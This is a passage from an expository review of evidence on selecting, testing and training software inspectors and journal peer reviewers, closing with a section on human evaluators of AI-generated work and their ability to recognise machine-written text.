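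If one averages the three runs anyway, stable differences between pairs account for about 40% to 50% of the variance and technique for about 13%. The inspectors therefore account for three or four times as much variance as technique, compared with ten times in the raw NASA figures and far more in Hatton's. Hatton's ratio is higher partly because the checklist had so little effect, and partly because the remaining variance there includes luck and effort as well as skill. The differences at Bosch may also be less stable than they look, because the developers read the two modules on consecutive days, and someone who was ill or bored that week would have seemed consistently poor.

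Another organisation might get a different ratio. *Variation Factors in the Design and Analysis of Replicated Controlled Experiments* (2014) compares three experiments on code inspection and unit testing, which checks small parts of a program by running them. Two used the same design and materials, yet their results differed significantly, partly because of factors nobody had meant to vary. A ratio from a telecommunications company in 1998 is therefore only a rough guide for anyone else. It does suggest that inspectors usually differ more than techniques do, but by a smaller margin than the best and worst scores imply.

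## Whether good inspectors can be identified in advance

A manager can make use of differences between inspectors only if they know beforehand who is likely to do well. The usual clues are a candidate's experience, qualifications, reputation and opinion of their own ability. The alternative is a trial inspection, in which candidates search a document seeded with defects and the manager counts how many they find.

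### What a prediction is worth

Suppose a manager gives every candidate a score, such as years of experience or the result of a trial, and picks those with the highest. A standard formula from personnel selection gives the expected gain over picking at random:

$$\text{gain} = i \times r \times \sigma$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of inspectors' results, and *r* is the correlation between the selection score and later results. For a trial inspection that resembles the real work, *r* is the retest reliability, the correlation between the same people's scores on two comparable inspections. The selection intensity, *i*, is how many standard deviations the chosen candidates' average selection score is above the average for all candidates. If scores follow a bell curve, *i* is 0.80 for the top half, 1.27 for the top quarter and 1.75 for the top tenth.

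With a reliability of 0.5, the top quarter can expect to keep only half of their lead on the next document.

The engineers in Hatton's checklist experiment had a standard deviation of 5.12 defects. Picking the top quarter with an assumed reliability of 0.5 would gain

$$1.27 \times 0.5 \times 5.12 \approx 3.3 \text{ defects}$$

per inspector, about a quarter more than the average of 13.4 without a checklist. The checklist itself added 0.57 defects. Selection would match that with a reliability of 0.57 / (1.27 × 5.12), or about 0.09, so even a very poor predictor would do as well as this checklist.

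That is an easy standard to meet, though. Perspective-based reading added about 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations in its more successful trials, and picking the top quarter matches this only if the correlation is between about 0.4 and 0.55. Selection also requires more candidates than places. With four candidates for one place, the best is expected to score only 1.03 standard deviations above average, which reduces the gain to 2.6 defects. Selection gains nothing if everyone on the team has to inspect, but a good technique still helps.

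### Experience and degrees

Wong and Wilson asked their 192 students how long they had spent reviewing software. About a quarter had any reviewing experience, and the average was three months. Reviewing experience correlated at 0.18 with the number of true defects a student found, so it accounted for about 3% of the variance. Of two students picked at random, the one with more reviewing experience would find more defects about 56% of the time.

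Students with more reviewing experience also wrote fewer incomplete reports, and this correlation was stronger, at −0.26. A report too vague to identify a real defect did not count as true, so part of the 0.18 correlation may reflect clearer writing rather than better detection.

The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.31. The students, mostly aged 19 to 22, differed little in experience, so the correlation could well be higher in a group ranging from no experience to 20 years.

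Wong and Wilson report a correlation of 0.05 between experience in the software industry and true defects, and mark it as significant. It can't be, because with 192 students a correlation at least that large in either direction would occur about half the time if there were no relationship. Their regression table instead lists a correlation of 0.54 for the same relationship, next to a share of variance of 3%, although 0.54 squared is 29%. Wong and Wilson advise managers to treat both reviewing experience and industry experience as important when choosing a reviewer, but their data support this weakly for reviewing experience and hardly at all for industry experience.

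Studies of professionals are more useful to a manager who is hiring. Carver, Nagappan and Page (2008), in *The Impact of Educational Background on the Effectiveness of Requirements Inspections*, tested over 70 professionals at Microsoft. Neither industrial experience nor a higher degree made a significant difference, but people who had written requirements found significantly more defects. So did people whose degrees were in subjects unrelated to computer science.

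Albayrak and Carver (2014), in *Investigation of individual factors impacting the effectiveness of requirements inspections*, repeated the experiment with 69 professional developers at three companies in Turkey. Those with degrees related to software engineering again did worse, which makes the earlier result harder to dismiss as a fluke. This time experience mattered too, as did proficiency in English and which company people worked for.

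One possible explanation is that trained programmers fill gaps without noticing them. Someone who would automatically reset the keypad's count after a correct code may not see that the requirement never mentions the reset. Another is that software companies hire people without a computing degree only if they are impressive in some other way. In that case, a manager could still use the pattern to choose among existing staff, but it would be a poor reason to recruit more people without computing degrees. Both experiments used requirements documents, which are mostly ordinary prose, so the result may not apply to code.

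The findings about industrial experience conflict less than they seem to. If the true correlation were 0.18, an experiment with 70 people would find a significant result only about one time in three, so a null result at Microsoft and a positive one in Turkey are both unsurprising. A study of security reviews was also too small to detect a correlation of that size reliably. When 30 hired developers searched a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, none of them found all seven, and more experience did not necessarily make a developer more effective. With 30 people, however, a correlation has to reach 0.36 to be significant, and reliably detecting one of 0.18 takes about 240 people.

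In McMeekin and colleagues' study, professionals clearly outperformed students, so checking experience probably helps a manager avoid complete beginners. Among professional developers, however, years of experience seem to predict inspection skill only weakly.

### Which kinds of experience help

Carver examined more specific kinds of background in his thesis, using data from NASA, university classes and the Brazilian trials. These are some of his conclusions for inspections of requirements documents:

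| Background | Did people with more of it find more defects? |
|---|---|
| Working as a tester | Yes |
| Writing requirements | Yes |
| Working as a developer | Yes |
| Experience in the assigned perspective | Yes, with perspective-based reading |
| Reading comprehension in the document's language | Yes, among non-native speakers who had worked in it |
| Designing software from requirements | No |
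| Earlier inspections | Not with detailed techniques, but yes if they were in the same style |

Carver singles out testing experience in his advice to practitioners, reasoning that testing and inspection both require analytical skill. The last row may surprise managers, who would naturally ask a candidate about previous inspections. Those inspections seem to matter only if they resembled the new one.

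The table lists hypotheses to test more than established findings. Carver split inspectors into high- and low-experience groups, compared the groups' averages on dozens of measures, and looked for trends without requiring statistical significance. Some factors will look helpful by chance in a search like that. Of the 17 hypotheses he lists as supported or refined by later data, only five stayed unchanged. The others needed a condition added or removed, such as one about the technique in use.

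Reading comprehension and experience writing requirements are the best-supported predictors of a good inspector, because the studies of professionals agree. In the Microsoft experiment, people who had written requirements did significantly better, and in the Turkish one, English proficiency mattered. Both results are plausible, since someone who has written specifications knows what authors tend to leave out, and an inspector who struggles with the language will miss defects that depend on a single word.

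Carver also noticed that using a reading technique often cancelled out the effect of experience. He could not tell whether techniques helped the weaker inspectors, held back the stronger ones, or did both. Selection and technique may therefore partly replace each other, since a manager gains less from choosing people by background if everyone follows a procedure that evens out their results.

Practice may have a similar effect. On the more complex part of the taxi system that Winkler and colleagues used, the standard deviation in the share of defects found was 17.2 percentage points among students who read that part first and 5.5 among those who had already inspected the other part. Even if the reliability stayed at 0.5, the gain from picking the top quarter would fall from about 11 points to 3.5. It might fall further, because with 30 seeded defects in that part, chance alone could produce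 a standard deviation of up to 9 points, so there may have been no lasting differences left to select for. The most qualified students found only a slightly larger share of the defects than the least qualified, although on the complex part they found significantly more per hour.

### Memory, reputation and self-rating

Inspectors can find some defects only by considering distant parts of a program together. In the keypad's code, one file might count wrong codes, another might lock the door when the count reaches three, and a third might open the door after a correct code without resetting the count. Each file looks correct by itself. Researchers call such defects delocalized, and finding them probably depends on working memory, the short-term storage people use while thinking.

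One possible predictor is working memory capacity, which Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli studied in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019). Fifty people, mostly professional developers, reviewed one small code change and two larger ones. According to *First Come First Served* (2022), a paper on how file order affects reviews, working memory correlated with effectiveness at finding delocalized defects.

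A memory test would be a narrow basis for choosing inspectors, although it's quick and needs no seeded document. Many defects, such as the missing reset rule in the keypad requirement, sit in a single sentence, and finding them depends more on knowing what to ask than on memory. *First Come First Served* also cites a study by Bergersen and Gustafsson in which working memory influenced programming performance through programmers' knowledge. If the same is true of inspection, a manager could learn more by testing inspectors' knowledge directly.

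Researchers often rely on reputation to identify good reviewers. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), which examines how people review code, recruited reviewers whose colleagues recommended them as great or who had at least ten years of reviewing experience. Most held leadership and mentoring roles and reviewed code every day. This is a sensible way to find experienced people to observe, but it does not show that they find more defects than their colleagues.

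A reputation for good reviewing is hard to interpret because colleagues see what a reviewer reports but rarely what the reviewer misses. Someone who explains problems clearly and suggests design improvements may deserve that reputation and still overlook a third of the serious defects. At Lucent, some inspectors raised many issues that their colleagues rejected, so anyone who judges reviewers by how much they say could easily pick the wrong person.

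Self-ratings have some predictive value. Carver found that people who said they were comfortable reviewing requirements tended to find more defects, at least when they read ad hoc or with a procedural checklist. But these people were participants in experiments and had little reason to exaggerate, whereas job candidates have a strong incentive to. Carver also warns that self-reported experience may be neither consistent nor accurate, and recommends replacing it with something like a test.

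### Trial inspections

Carver had already used a test of this kind in his 2002 experiment. Before the training, students had 15 minutes to find defects in an excerpt from a requirements document and write test cases for it. Half the students had an excerpt about a video shop and half had one about a cash machine, and they swapped excerpts for a second test after the training. His chapter on the experiment does not include a correlation between these scores and what the students found in the full inspection, so it is unclear whether the 15-minute test identified the better inspectors.

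A trial's advantage over the other clues is that it samples the task itself. *Inspector Qualification* quotes a passage in which Biffl and Halling suggest comparing people's records instead. Records take less work to collect and show how people work on an ordinary day, but a trial is fairer because it gives everyone the same document with the same known defects. Records come from inspections of different documents, and nobody knows how many defects each inspector missed.

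In the security review, developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also reported more false ones, so a manager who counted only real defects would favour people who report everything that looks odd. Wong and Wilson's count of net defects avoids this by deducting false positives. Disagreement between markers seems to be a minor problem, since the two lecturers who assessed all the reports in Wong and Wilson's experiment had an agreement of 0.90.

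The trial also needs enough defects, because scores from a short exercise with only a handful would mostly reflect luck. Suppose inspectors' true detection rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and their scores otherwise vary only by chance. With 10 seeded defects in each document, the correlation between inspectors' scores on two trials would be about 0.29. With 40, it would be about 0.62.

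Several trials are better than one because luck partly averages out. If a single trial has reliability *r*, the average of *k* trials has a correlation with a later inspection of

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r + (1-r)/k}}$$

The table shows how many more defects per inspector this yields if the manager picks the top quarter and the standard deviation is again 5.12.

| Reliability of one trial | Gain from one trial | Gain from the average of four |
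|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| 0.70 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

If the reliability is 0.25, choosing inspectors by a single trial gains only slightly more than choosing them by reviewing experience, which gains 1.2 defects based on Wong and Wilson's correlation. Asking about experience also takes almost no time. Using four trials helps, but if each lasts an hour, choosing five inspectors from 20 candidates takes 80 hours of the candidates' time instead of 20. The extra 60 hours gain less than one defect per inspector in each later inspection, so they are worthwhile only if the chosen people will inspect often.

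These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. They are based on the assumptions that scores follow a bell curve, that the trial resembles the real work, and that inspectors differ as much on the job as Hatton's engineers did. Candidates also try hard when a job depends on the result, so a trial is a better measure of what they can do at their best than of how carefully they will read a dull specification six months later.

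The retest reliability of individual inspectors is the most important number in the table and the least certain. None of the inspection experiments described so far reports it for inspectors using the same technique twice. The nearest figures are correlations for people who changed methods between tasks. Kitchenham and colleagues found correlations of 0.2 to 0.3, and those for pairs of inspectors at Bosch ranged from about 0 to almost 0.8. If the true value is near the bottom of this range, selecting inspectors by trial is barely worth the trouble, but if it is near the top, selection beats any reading technique tested so far.

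Some existing data could narrow the range. Winkler and colleagues' students each inspected twice with the same technique, but the published results give only averages and spreads for each session. The participants in the working memory experiment each did three reviews, and Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2018) have made the raw data public, so anyone could calculate how consistent each person was. Carver proposed an experiment to find out whether people improve with practice, in which everyone inspects two similar documents and half the group starts on each. The same scores would also give the retest reliability. A company could run this experiment with its current inspectors and two seeded documents before it spent anything on testing candidates.

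## Whether inspection skill can be taught or written down

Whether a company can teach its staff to read like its best inspector depends on why she finds so many defects. If she follows a method she could describe, someone can write it down as a reading technique for her colleagues. The technique is then a way to share her expertise, not really an alternative to it. If she succeeds because she knows the subject, written instructions can't replace her.

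The office keypad could have a defect of either kind. Anyone who follows the instruction "for every count, ask what resets it" has a good chance of noticing the missing reset rule, even if they know nothing about locks. But suppose the requirement should also have said that the lock must never stop people inside from leaving. An inspector who knows the fire regulations will probably think of this at once, but a careful reader without that knowledge could apply the instruction to every count and still miss it.

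Once she has pointed out the problem, though, someone can add a question about exits to the checklist for the next door. Subject knowledge can also be written down as instructions, but only for defects that somebody has already foreseen.

### What each explanation predicts

| | If skill is mostly method | If skill is mostly subject knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Good inspectors describing how they work | They can state a general procedure | They can explain particular defects, but not a procedure |
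| Good inspectors reading about an unfamiliar subject | They keep most of their lead | They lose most of it |
| Novices with written instructions | They largely catch up | They improve only on defects the instructions point to |
| Novices after a course on the subject | Little change | Large improvement |

Inspection skill might also come from practice and be hard to put into words. An experienced programmer who recognises a sorting routine at a glance may be unable to say how. If inspection skill is like this, manuals and lectures would not help much, and people would have to learn by inspecting many documents and finding out each time what they had missed.

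Research on programmers gives some support to both columns of the table. *Expertise in Software Design*, by Sonnentag, Niessen and Volmer, describes two studies of people who switched to an unfamiliar way of programming, though neither study was about inspection. In one, 22 computer scientists with more than two years' experience of an older design approach did no better with a new one than 24 business students, and did worse on some details. The other defined experts by performance rather than length of experience, and found that they transferred their skills to a new language faster and with fewer errors. Years of experience may therefore build mostly knowledge that doesn't transfer, while outstanding performance may include a more general skill.

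### What skilled reviewers do differently

If experts have a method, it should show in how they read. In *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers’ Eye Movement*, Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues recorded where five graduate students looked while searching six C programs, each 12 to 23 lines long with one seeded defect. The students read ad hoc and tended to begin with a quick pass through the whole program, which the researchers call a scan. They looked at 73% of the lines in the first 30% of the time.

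Uwano and colleagues measured how long each student took to look at 80% of the lines. When this first scan was shorter than 0.8 of the average, finding the defect took up to 2.5 times as long as average. When the scan was longer, students found the defect faster than average. The obvious advice is easy to write down, since it is just to read everything once before looking closely at anything.

However, the result comes from only 27 usable reviews by five students, who chose how long to scan. Students who understood a program well may have done much of the checking on the first pass, in which case their understanding would explain both the long scan and the quick detection. Telling a colleague to spend longer on the first pass would not give them that understanding.

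*The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes a 2012 replication by Sharif, Falcone and Maletic, which also found that longer scans were associated with quicker defect detection. But the experts did better than the novices and had shorter scans. Bednarik and colleagues, by contrast, had reported in 2006 that experts spend more time than novices on the initial reading. A long first scan therefore doesn't reliably indicate expertise, even if it often accompanies a successful review.

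Effective inspectors also tend to switch rapidly between related diagrams. Hungerford, Hevner and Collins found this in *Reviewing software diagrams* (2004), in which 12 experienced developers thought aloud while reviewing a design with two types of diagram, one showing what data the system stores and the other how data moves through it. Sonnentag and colleagues describe something similar in program comprehension, where high performers alternated between the code and the real-world subject it dealt with, while poor performers stuck to one or the other.

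Switching between two descriptions of the same thing is a sensible way to find contradictions between them, but it may work only for people who know what they are looking for. Researchers who tracked developers' eyes during maintenance work found that "thrashing", or darting about the code, was associated with lower effectiveness. An observer could easily confuse thrashing with switching, and a novice told to switch often may end up thrashing.

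Most eye-tracking experiments use tiny programs, so it is hard to know whether their findings apply to real work. *Human Attention During Localization* (2025) is more realistic. Its 11 programmers each spent 1.5 to 2 hours looking for up to six memory bugs in large, popular C programs. With so few people, though, one or two individuals could easily account for a difference between successful and unsuccessful readers, and observation alone can't establish what caused their success.

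Sonnentag and colleagues make the same objection to research on software expertise in general. Experts' habits may cause their performance or be a by-product of it. An expert who finds the code easy has attention to spare for a second diagram. To show that switching helps, researchers would have to assign some reviewers to switch and others not to, and none of these studies did that.

### Whether experts can say what they do

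Uwano and colleagues interviewed their students twice. When the students saw only the code, most described general policies, such as reading the main function first. When they also saw a replay of their own eye movements, they explained why they had checked one line and skipped another. One student had assumed an input step was correct because it was written in a typical way. The researchers suggest using recordings of experts for training. The interviews at least show that people can describe more of their method when something prompts their memory.

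Sonnentag and colleagues cite a study of 40 professionals in which high-performing software designers named twice as many strategies as moderate performers when asked what they would recommend to an inexperienced colleague. This fits the idea that experts have a method they can state, but it doesn't show that hearing it would help the colleague.

The highly regarded reviewers in *Code Review Comprehension* used opportunistic strategies, adapting their approach to each change. A fixed list of steps can't capture this. One could write rules for when to use each approach, but reviewers would still have to recognise which situation they were in, and that may be the difficult part.

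Researchers can also write a reading technique without asking an expert. In *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code*, Dunsmore (2002) started from the defects that inspectors found hardest to detect. Many were delocalized, so he designed a technique in which inspectors write an abstract specification of each piece of code as they go. He later developed two others, a checklist and a form of use-case reading, and recommends that teams combine at least two techniques. Good inspectors presumably work out some of this for themselves.

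### Giving people a written strategy

*Explicit Programming Strategies* (2019) tested whether programmers do better when they follow a written strategy than when they choose their own. For a debugging task, the strategy was to search backwards from the failure to its cause. Programmers who had to follow it made significantly more progress (*p* = 0.0008). For a design task, the strategy was to write tests before the code. Programmers who had to follow it wrote significantly more tests, but their programs did not meet significantly more of the requirements.

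Many participants said they already knew these strategies, yet tended not to use them when they had a choice. Those who had to use them often came to appreciate them. Writing a method down may therefore help partly by making people do what they already know. Debugging differs from inspection, though, because the programmer knows that something is wrong and has a place to start.

A later experiment tested explicit strategies for code review with 70 professional developers hired from an outsourcing company in India. Researchers randomly assigned them to read ad hoc, with an 18-item checklist, or with a "guided" checklist. In the guided version, software took reviewers through the same items one class and one method at a time, highlighted the relevant code, and made them tick each item before continuing. Everyone reviewed one small change with three defects and two large ones with nine and ten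 defects.

The developers found very few of the defects with any of the three methods. On average they found 12.5% of the defects in the small change, and 7.5% and 2.4% in the large ones, the last being about a quarter of one defect per person. Scores this low left little room for a difference between techniques to appear.

The guided checklist was associated with better defect detection in the small change, but this association disappeared when the researchers controlled for stress, working hours and time spent on the review. The guided checklist seemed to worsen detection in the first large change, and the plain checklist seemed to improve it in the second. Several of these results were significant only at the 10% level, and the researchers tested many relationships, so some would probably have appeared by chance. Developers with the guided checklist took about half an hour longer over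 the whole experiment. The researchers didn't retest the developers later, so there is no evidence about lasting effects.

The developers' understanding of the code may be more informative than the defects they found. After each review they answered questions about the code, and on the large changes they got fewer than half right. The checklist had told them what kinds of thing to look for, with at least one item relevant to each defect. This fits the view that instructions can't replace knowledge of the code, but it is not a clean test, because no group received an explanation of the code first. Most of the developers also did not regularly review code, and more than half had already worked over eight hours that day.

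### Instructions or a specialist

Medical journals have tested the value of knowledge more directly. In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned manuscripts at a Spanish journal to four groups. Two clinical reviewers read every manuscript. The first group received only this review. In the second, a statistician also reviewed the manuscript. In the third, the clinical reviewers received a suggestion to use a reporting checklist. The fourth group had both the statistician and the checklist suggestion.

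The researchers measured how much 115 manuscripts improved between submission and the final version, on a scale from 36 to 180. Adding a statistician raised the improvement by 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). Suggesting a checklist raised it by 0.9 points, which was not significant (−0.3 to 2.1). Some of the statistician's largest effects were on quantitative methods and study design, where one would expect statistical knowledge to matter.

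This favours subject knowledge, but the comparison was somewhat unfair to the checklist. Adding a statistician also meant three reviews instead of two, so part of the 5.5 points may come from the extra review. The letter to reviewers only suggested using the checklist, and Cobo and colleagues did not ask whether they had used it. A later trial at the same journal added a separate review to look for missing checklist items. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, that trial's results suggested a small improvement in the papers but were not conclusive.

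Checklists can do better when the task is to notice that something is absent. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* compared journals' usual review process with junior researchers who had some training and an online tool based on CONSORT, a standard list of what a report of a randomised trial should contain. Across 119 trial reports, the juniors were more accurate than the usual reviewers at detecting inadequate reporting. The usual reviewers had many other things to assess, so this does not make the juniors better reviewers overall.

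Perhaps the two explanations apply to different defects. People who understand a subject can list what a document should include, and others can then check for it. But judging whether the contents are right usually takes some knowledge of the subject. For the keypad, an inspector can use a checklist to confirm that there is a reset rule, but needs to know something about security to judge whether the rule is safe.

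### Training reviewers with seeded defects

The best evidence on teaching people to find defects also comes from medicine. Bottger and Yetton's successful training concerned the moon exercise, and Wong and Wilson's null result came from students whom nobody had assigned to training. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a randomised trial with about 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor defects into each of three published reports of randomised trials.

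Every reviewer read the first paper before any training. One group then attended a full-day course on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial critically. A second group received a self-study package made from the same materials, and a third had no training. The second paper arrived two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later. The table shows the average number of major defects found.

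| Group | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Full-day course | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

On the second paper, the package raised the number of defects found by one out of nine, or 11 percentage points, and the course raised it by 9 percentage points. Both differences were clearly significant. *Keep calm and carry on* gives the standard deviation between reviewers on the first paper as 1.9 defects, so the effects were about 0.5 and 0.4 standard deviations. These effects are close to those of perspective-based reading in its more successful trials with individuals. The package would account for 6% or 7% of the variance.

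Luck explains part of the spread between reviewers, as it does in software inspection. With only nine defects and an average of 2.6 found, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.4 defects, which leaves a standard deviation of about 1.3 for real differences between reviewers. The mailed package therefore moved an average reviewer roughly three-quarters of the way to the level of a reviewer one standard deviation above average.

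On the third paper, the trained reviewers found slightly more defects than before, but the untrained group improved by more. The trained reviewers' lead fell from about 1.0 to 0.7 defects for the package and from 0.8 to 0.5 for the course. These remaining differences were not significant once Schroter and colleagues adjusted for earlier scores and multiple comparisons. They conclude that the benefit was no longer apparent, and later researchers often repeat this.

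*What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reaches a slightly different answer. It reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 defects and untrained reviewers 2.7, which matches the third paper's results when its two trained groups are combined. The difference is 0.55 defects (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90). Some benefit therefore probably lasted, though Cochrane has little confidence in the estimate.

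One reason for caution is that many reviewers dropped out, and those who did had found fewer defects on the first paper. Schroter and colleagues suspect that some people in the self-taught group did not return a second review because they had never used the package, which would make the package look more effective than it was. The trial also counted the seeded defects that reviewers reported, but not their false positives. Trained reviewers were more likely to recommend rejection, which was the right decision for these papers but might not be for better ones.

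The self-taught reviewers did at least as well as those who spent a day with instructors, so it seems that whatever the course taught can be written down. Critical appraisal is partly a procedure, such as checking how patients were assigned to groups, and partly knowledge of why biased assignment matters. The trial taught both together, so it is hard to say which of them the reviewers learned.

Even with training, reviewers missed nearly two-thirds of the major defects. A later analysis of the same trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), found that reviewers detected biased randomisation most often. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers were especially poor at finding defects in how a paper described the study's context. The papers were outside their usual subjects, so they may have lacked the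 knowledge to notice these defects.

It is uncertain whether longer training in the subject would help more. Schroter and colleagues cite observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. But Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, studied 2,856 reviews by 306 reviewers and found that formal training in critical appraisal or statistics did not predict how highly editors rated their work. People who choose to study statistics differ from those who don't, so neither result shows the effect of the training itself.

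Knowledge of the particular task may be quicker to pass on. Sonnentag and colleagues describe a field experiment in which software developers performed significantly better on complex tasks after a 15-minute talk about the task with a senior designer. Inspectors might also benefit from a short conversation with someone who knows the system, but the experiment did not measure defect detection.

### Practice without feedback

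The largest improvement in any of these studies came from inspecting again. In Winkler and colleagues' experiment with the taxi system, inspectors improved in the second session by about 1.3 standard deviations on the complex part and 0.9 on the simple one. They also found defects faster, going from 2.7 to 4.4 an hour on the complex part and from 5.3 to 7.4 on the simple one.

Because assignment was random, the first session probably caused the improvement. This doesn't show that the students learned to inspect better in general, since both parts shared some documentation. On the complex part, false positives made up 63% of reports among beginners and 56% among students in their second session, but on the simple part they rose from 37% to 42%. If the students had become better inspectors, one would expect the share to fall on both parts.

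Practice seems to help much less when the subject changes. The untrained *BMJ* reviewers also read several documents with seeded defects, but each was about a different study. They found roughly 2.6 defects in the first paper, like the other groups, then 2.1 in the second and 2.7 in the third. The papers may have differed in difficulty, but the reviewers showed no sign of the large improvement that Winkler and colleagues saw. Much of that improvement therefore probably came from subject knowledge, which a manager can build by keeping the same inspectors on the same system.

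NASA's developers always used perspective-based reading second, and a quarter of the gain in Vienna would account for all of their apparent improvement with it. However, they moved to different documents, so they had less familiar material to build on.

Winkler and colleagues did not test whether the gain lasted. Their procedure had students train, inspect individually and hand in their results, with no step for learning which defects they had missed. Participants in the *BMJ* trial were not told what they had missed in the test papers either. Practice with feedback on missed defects is a different treatment, which has long been a popular idea but has not been tested much.

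### Mentors, ratings and missed defects

Working alongside an expert ought to provide such feedback. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, randomly assigned new reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* to work with or without a mentor. The mentors came from the top 5% of the journal's reviewers. For each of their first three manuscripts, those with a mentor could discuss their review by email or telephone with a mentor who was reviewing the same paper.

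The researchers compared editors' ratings of 24 mentored reviewers and 22 others on a five-point scale. The mentored reviewers averaged 3.5 and the others 3.4, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −0.4 to 0.6. The data are therefore compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or no benefit. The mentored group's ratings did not improve faster over time than the other group's.

This result counts against the idea that reviewers pick up expertise through contact with skilled colleagues, but the mentoring was light. The pairs were in contact an average of 2.6 times over three reviews, and the mentors chose what to discuss. The mentors had shown that they could review well, but they had not shown that they could explain how they did it. Editors' ratings also cover much besides finding defects, such as how useful a review is to the paper's authors.

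*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines five comparisons of training, mentoring and feedback, with 616 reviewers in total, and finds no effect on the quality of reviews. In the two comparisons that tested feedback, reviewers received a copy of the editor's rating. A reviewer cannot tell from a score of three out of five that they overlooked biased randomisation, or where in the paper they should have seen it.

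Houry and colleagues think reviewers would need prompt, detailed feedback and a quick chance to try again in order to improve. Sonnentag and colleagues similarly expect deliberate practice, meaning regular, effortful exercises aimed at improving, to matter in software, but their evidence comes from music, sport and insurance work. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* proposes having reviewers practise on test manuscripts, which would at least make it possible to measure what they miss.

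Experiments support teaching a procedure for debugging and for finding defects that a checklist can name, but results for inspection in general are inconsistent. The evidence for teaching the subject is mostly indirect, except for the *BMJ* training, which taught both the subject and a procedure. None of these trials directly tested the third way to pass on skill, practice with feedback on missed defects.

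Such a test would not be hard to design. Two groups would inspect the same series of seeded documents, and after each document one group would see the defects it had missed. Both groups would then inspect a document on a new subject, immediately and again six months later. If the feedback improved performance by half a standard deviation, as the *BMJ* package did, the researchers would need about 64 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Seeded documents are important because an inspector at work seldom gets this kind of feedback. A defect she missed may surface only months later, when a user complains, and the complaint usually goes to whoever has to repair the program.

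## Choosing, training and instructing people who evaluate long AI work

Like software inspectors, people who evaluate long AI work mostly read alone, miss some defects and report some problems that aren't real. In both fields, choosing the best people helps only if they stay good from one piece of work to the next.

But nobody has seeded the defects, so an organisation rarely learns what its evaluators missed. Often there is no agreed answer either. If an AI system writes the specification for the office keypad, evaluators can check whether it says when the count resets, but they have to judge whether ten minutes is a sensible time to lock people out. Many of the important questions about a research report also require judgement.

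The volume is also far larger. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Each scientist took more than four hours, on average, to judge the reviews of one paper. The AI conference AAAI has run AI reviewers on all 22,977 papers in its main track. Judging those reviews with the same care would take almost 100,000 hours.

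Many people who use AI-generated code do not read all of it. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, only 25% said they read every line before running it, and all but one had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. The correlation between years of experience and careful reading was 0.27, so experience accounts for about 7% of the variation. In another survey, *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), about 45% of professionals said they always check AI code before using it. Both surveys rely on self-reports, but they suggest that hiring experienced evaluators does not guarantee that they will read all of the work.

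### Recognising machine text

Some older research on evaluators tested a simpler skill, recognizing machine-written text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) gave online workers five short texts each. The 390 workers who judged texts by GPT-3, then a leading language model, were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing.

Clark and colleagues then gave 1,170 other workers one of three kinds of brief training. Accuracy rose to 52% with written advice on what to look for, 53% with side-by-side comparisons of human and machine texts, and 55% with three practice texts that included answers and explanations. Only the practice texts made a significant difference. They raised accuracy by 0.25 standard deviations and explained about 1.5% of the variance, but their effect was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately.

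That effect size implies a standard deviation between workers of about 22 percentage points, which is what we would expect if everyone guessed on five texts. So there is no sign that some workers were better than others, and a selection test would have picked the lucky ones. The practice texts did change what workers paid attention to: in samples of their comments, the share about content doubled from 25% to 50%, while the share about spelling, style and other aspects of form fell. As with the checklist in Cooper's experiment, it was much easier to shift people's attention than to improve their results.

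Long experience seems to help far more than a few minutes of training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, first tested five people, one of whom edited AI text every day and scored almost perfectly. They then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds to that person's. This group of five "experts" recognised 92.7% of the articles by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and mistook only 3.3% of the human-written ones for AI text. For the four people who rarely or never used AI for writing, those rates were 56.7% and 52.5%. Neither group received training or feedback. The non-experts rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average and the experts at 4.4, so asking people how sure they were would not have separated the two groups very well.

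Background alone was enough to find four more good evaluators, which is unusually encouraging for anyone who has to choose them. But the study had only nine people, with backgrounds at opposite ends of the range, and the experts' skill was less stable than it looked. One expert made a single mistake in the first 60 articles and 15 in the next 60, when the AI articles came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another recognised 87% of GPT-4o's articles as AI-written but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer model. A test used to select evaluators may therefore stop being valid whenever the AI system changes. Using several people helped a lot. A majority vote of the five experts was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

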